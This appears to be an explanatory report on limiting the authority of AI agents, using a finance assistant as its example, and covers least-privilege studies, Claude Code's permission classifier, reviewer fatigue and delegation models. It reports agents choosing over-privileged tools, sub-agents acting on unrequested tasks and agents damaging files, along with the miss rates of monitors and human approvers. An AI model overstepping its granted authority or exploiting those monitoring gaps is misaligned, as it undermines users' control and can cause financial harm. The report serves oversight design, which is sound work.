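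Agents often use more authority than a job needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose the more privileged tool in over 30% of cases. Blocking such a choice does little harm to task performance if the agent then switches to the other tool. Developers can also train agents to stay within the authority a task needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) defines the authority sufficient for each of 1,500 training tasks and penalizes the model only for exceeding it, so that the model does not learn to avoid actions it needs.

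Limits on authority that no invoice requires, such as access to payroll, therefore reduce the finance assistant's performance the least. If some invoices do require the authority, as with access to contracts, a limit will leave work unfinished unless the assistant can ask for an exception.

### Time, tokens and wrong refusals

Checking fixed rules adds almost no delay. The full check in *Bounded Agents* took a median of 0.05 milliseconds on an otherwise idle laptop. Most of the delay comes from what an agent does after a refusal, or from the check itself if a model performs it.

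Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier model that decides whether actions may run, so the user does not have to approve each one. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a second stage reasons about the action more carefully. Anthropic measured how often the classifier wrongly blocked actions on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and how often it failed to catch dangerous ones on 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorized.

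| Classifier | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The stricter setting catches more dangerous actions but refuses about twenty times as many harmless ones. The miss rates are rough estimates because they are based on only 52 dangerous actions.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a team makes 90 tool calls and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, the team has about a 30% chance of at least one wrong refusal (1 − 0.996⁹⁰, assuming independent errors). At 8.5%, it would get about eight wrong refusals. In Claude Code, a wrong refusal usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user.

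The classifier also reviews a task when the main agent hands it to a sub-agent, and reviews the sub-agent's actions before the result goes back. Anthropic added the first check because the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message inside the sub-agent, so any task would look authorized there, even if the user never asked for it.

### How people answer approval requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier post. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

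Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 13.6% of sessions, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

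These results supported a product change Anthropic wanted to make. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and people who reached 50 requests may have worked differently from the others. Even so, a catch rate near 14% is far too low for approval to be the only protection for payments. The testers would also have added little to the classifier, since they caught only six of the 116 commands it missed.

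People approve more at once as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the software approve everything in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That works for code that a developer can restore, but not for a payment that has already left the account.

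In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners' permission decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and how well they knew the agent. Time pressure also affected how closely they checked the agent's work. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. If the user has approved 30 invoices from Norvik Steel, the finance assistant should not conclude that she would approve the next one unseen.

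Some damage results from poor approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not make the effect clear. For example, it might show a command that ran a script but not what the script did.

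Better information helps reviewers, although it takes longer to read. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions by an agent. In one scenario, the user has allowed the agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent then asks to send the auditor a report, but the request doesn't show that the report contains the full invoice rows. Each interface below had 20 reviewers.

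| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action, user's limits and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the missing facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect might be due to chance, because the groups were small. Half the requests were unsafe, so these reviewers had more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one false invoice a year. Their catch rate of about 76% with the best interface is therefore probably higher than the finance department could expect.

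Together, these studies support Valente's warning about too many confirmations, which is a reason to keep the reserved core small. A batch summary that lists new suppliers and changed bank accounts is more like a plan than a string of permission requests, so the user may examine it more carefully. Neither Anthropic nor Hossain and colleagues tested a weekly payment run, so the company should test its own approvers by occasionally including a false invoice that cannot be paid.

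### The work of writing policies

The next table shows how many rules Muruaga wrote for each AgentDojo suite.

| Task suite | Tools | Action types | Forbidden pairs | Forbidden sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 32 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Banking | 13 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Travel | 28 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Messaging | 11 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The number of rules depends on the outcomes a company wants to prevent, not on how many tools it has. Travel has more than twice as many tools as banking but one fewer rule. The rule counts understate the work, because someone also has to assign each tool to an action type, identify the outcomes to prevent, and write the keywords the software uses to interpret the user's intent. Muruaga doesn't report how many hours this took.

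Ordinary users could write simpler rules themselves, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports that this gave them less protection. In the study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second group ruled only on the ten actions that a model had not already allowed, which included all seven excessive ones. The third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

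| Group | Excessive actions blocked | Requests per person | Time spent, including writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Model handles some actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Writes rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The time saved compared with approving everything was too small to be reliable.

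Excessive actions in this study were not always harmful. Almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which the user had not requested but might well have welcomed. The result for the finance assistant was more troubling, because 19 of the 31 people in the rules group who received a request to buy a $25 lounge pass approved it.

Developers also write broad rules. According to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users have written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules allow any Python or Node program. Such a rule takes seconds to write and permits almost anything. Auto mode sets these rules aside and comes with more than twenty of its own, which users can edit, so the vendor does most of the work of writing rules.

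A model could help classify tools. Yan had one label 100 unfamiliar tools by what they do, and its labels exactly matched the human labels for 69 of them. In a simulation on 120 tools, "never" rules based on the model's labels missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked. The finance department could have a model draft the labels, but a person should check every tool that can move money or send data.

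### How much discretion to give an agent

Economists have studied how tightly a principal should limit an agent that knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström introduced the standard model in the late 1970s. In it, the principal chooses the set of decisions the agent may take, and the agent picks the one it likes best. She cannot reward or fine the agent and, unlike in the model of formal and real authority, she does not review individual proposals.

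The finance assistant's budget for supplier checks is a simple example. The right amount to spend in a given week, in thousands of euros, is θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the agent can observe θ. It always aims to spend θ + b, where b is its bias towards overspending. If it spends a, the user's loss is (a − θ)², so large errors count much more than small ones.

Suppose the user sets a cap c. In weeks when θ is below c − b, the agent spends θ + b and her loss is b². In other weeks the agent spends c, and her loss is (c − θ)². Averaging over all values of θ gives

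L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The expected loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)² as the cap rises. The best cap is c = 1 − b, where this rate is zero, and it gives an expected loss of b² − 4b³/3. The three possible rules compare as follows for b = 0.2.

| Rule | What the agent spends | Expected loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discretion | Always €500 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | €289 |
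| Full discretion | Always €200 too much | 0.2² = 0.040 | €200 |
| Cap of 0.8 | €200 too much, but never over €800 | 0.04 − 0.0107 ≈ 0.029 | €171 |

The typical error is the square root of the expected loss, converted to euros. Fixing the amount at €500 does worst because it uses none of what the agent knows. The cap does better than full discretion because it takes effect only when the right amount is above €600. In those weeks the right amount averages €800, so the cap is correct on average.

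The best cap falls as the bias grows. At b = 0.5 it reaches 0.5, and since the agent always wants to spend at least that much, it has no discretion left. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) considers an agent that makes two such decisions. When its bias is 0.5 or more, separate caps would remove all discretion, but the best rule is a shared budget, which still leaves some. The agent wants to spend too much on both, so with a fixed total it has to use what it knows to divide the money.

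*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) extends the model beyond this special case. It gives conditions under which the best rule lets the agent choose anything within a single range, and shows that these conditions hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. A cap is the simplest rule of this kind.

The model leaves out much of what can go wrong with an AI agent. It assumes that the agent knows θ exactly, that its bias never changes, and that the user knows how large the bias is. We can relax these assumptions one at a time:

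- **Unknown bias.** If b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, it still averages 0.2, but the best cap falls from €800 to about €776. The larger bias matters more because losses grow with its square.
- **Manipulation.** Suppose there is a 10% chance each week that an attacker controls the agent and spends up to the cap. With b = 0.2, the best cap falls to about €707. This treats stolen money as ordinary overspending, so it probably understates how far the cap should fall.
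- **Error.** An agent that misjudges how many checks it needs may spend too little as well as too much. A cap prevents only some of the overspending.

If an agent's bias changes with circumstances, the form of the best rule can change as well as the numbers in it. *Random Cap* (2026) proposes drawing the cap at random to guarantee a result. It assumes a constant bias, which it describes as restrictive, and a random cap may no longer be best without that assumption. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds that when the bias varies, the best rule sometimes offers a fixed default, then a gap, then a range with random limits. Few finance departments would adopt such a rule, but the simple model supports a practical one, which is to give an agent with useful knowledge and a modest bias discretion over ordinary amounts and cap the highest ones.

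### A rule for reserving an action

A cap suits decisions about how much to spend, but whether an action needs a person's approval is a yes-or-no question. We can answer it by comparing expected costs. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is a misuse, H the harm if it goes ahead, and q the chance that the reviewer catches it. Let C be the cost of the review and W the expected value of good work that the reviewer wrongly blocks.

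Without a review, the expected loss is p × H. With one, some misuse still gets through, and the company also pays the other two costs, so the expected loss is p × H × (1 − q) + C + W. The review is worthwhile if it makes the loss smaller, which means that the company should reserve the action when

p × H × q > C + W

The next table applies this rule to two actions. The catch rate, the time per review and the share of good actions refused (14%) are close to the results for Hossain and colleagues' best interface. The other numbers are invented, including a wage of €40 an hour and costs of €5 for each good payment the reviewer refuses and €1 for each invoice the agent cannot read.

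| | Issue a payment | Read an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misuse, p | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harm, H | €5,000 | €20 |
| Reviewer's catch rate, q | 75% | 75% |
| **Expected harm prevented** | **€3.75** | **€0.015** |
| Review, C (33 seconds) | €0.37 | €0.37 |
| Good work blocked, W | €0.70 | €0.14 |
| **Cost of approval** | **€1.07** | **€0.51** |
| Reserve the action? | Yes | No |

With these numbers, if the harm equals the amount paid, approval is worthwhile for payments above about €1,430. The company could use a figure like this as its threshold for each supplier's total.

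The result for payments depends heavily on the reviewer's catch rate. At the same cost, approval stops being worthwhile when that rate falls below about 21%, and the testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6%. With a catch rate that low, the company would have to give the reviewer better information or replace her with a different safeguard, such as a list of approved accounts, rather than let payments run unchecked.

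If software already checks the payments, p and q should describe only the misuse that gets past it. The testers caught about 5% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier missed, so a human reviewer may add much less than her overall catch rate suggests, unless she has evidence that the software doesn't have.

Requiring approval for one action can also weaken the user's review of another. Suppose the company requires approval for reading each of forty invoices, and the extra requests lower the user's catch rate for bad payments among the forty from 75% to 50%. Reviewing the read requests would cost about €20 a week, and the additional bad payments that the user misses would add an expected €50.

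The rule is least reliable where p is hard to estimate, such as for rare attacks. Past records may show no misuse, and criminals will look for whatever the company leaves unreserved. An average also gives too little weight to a loss the company could not survive. The finance department should therefore require approval for any action that could empty the main account, even if the estimated chance of misuse is tiny, and have the bank set a daily limit that no approval can override.
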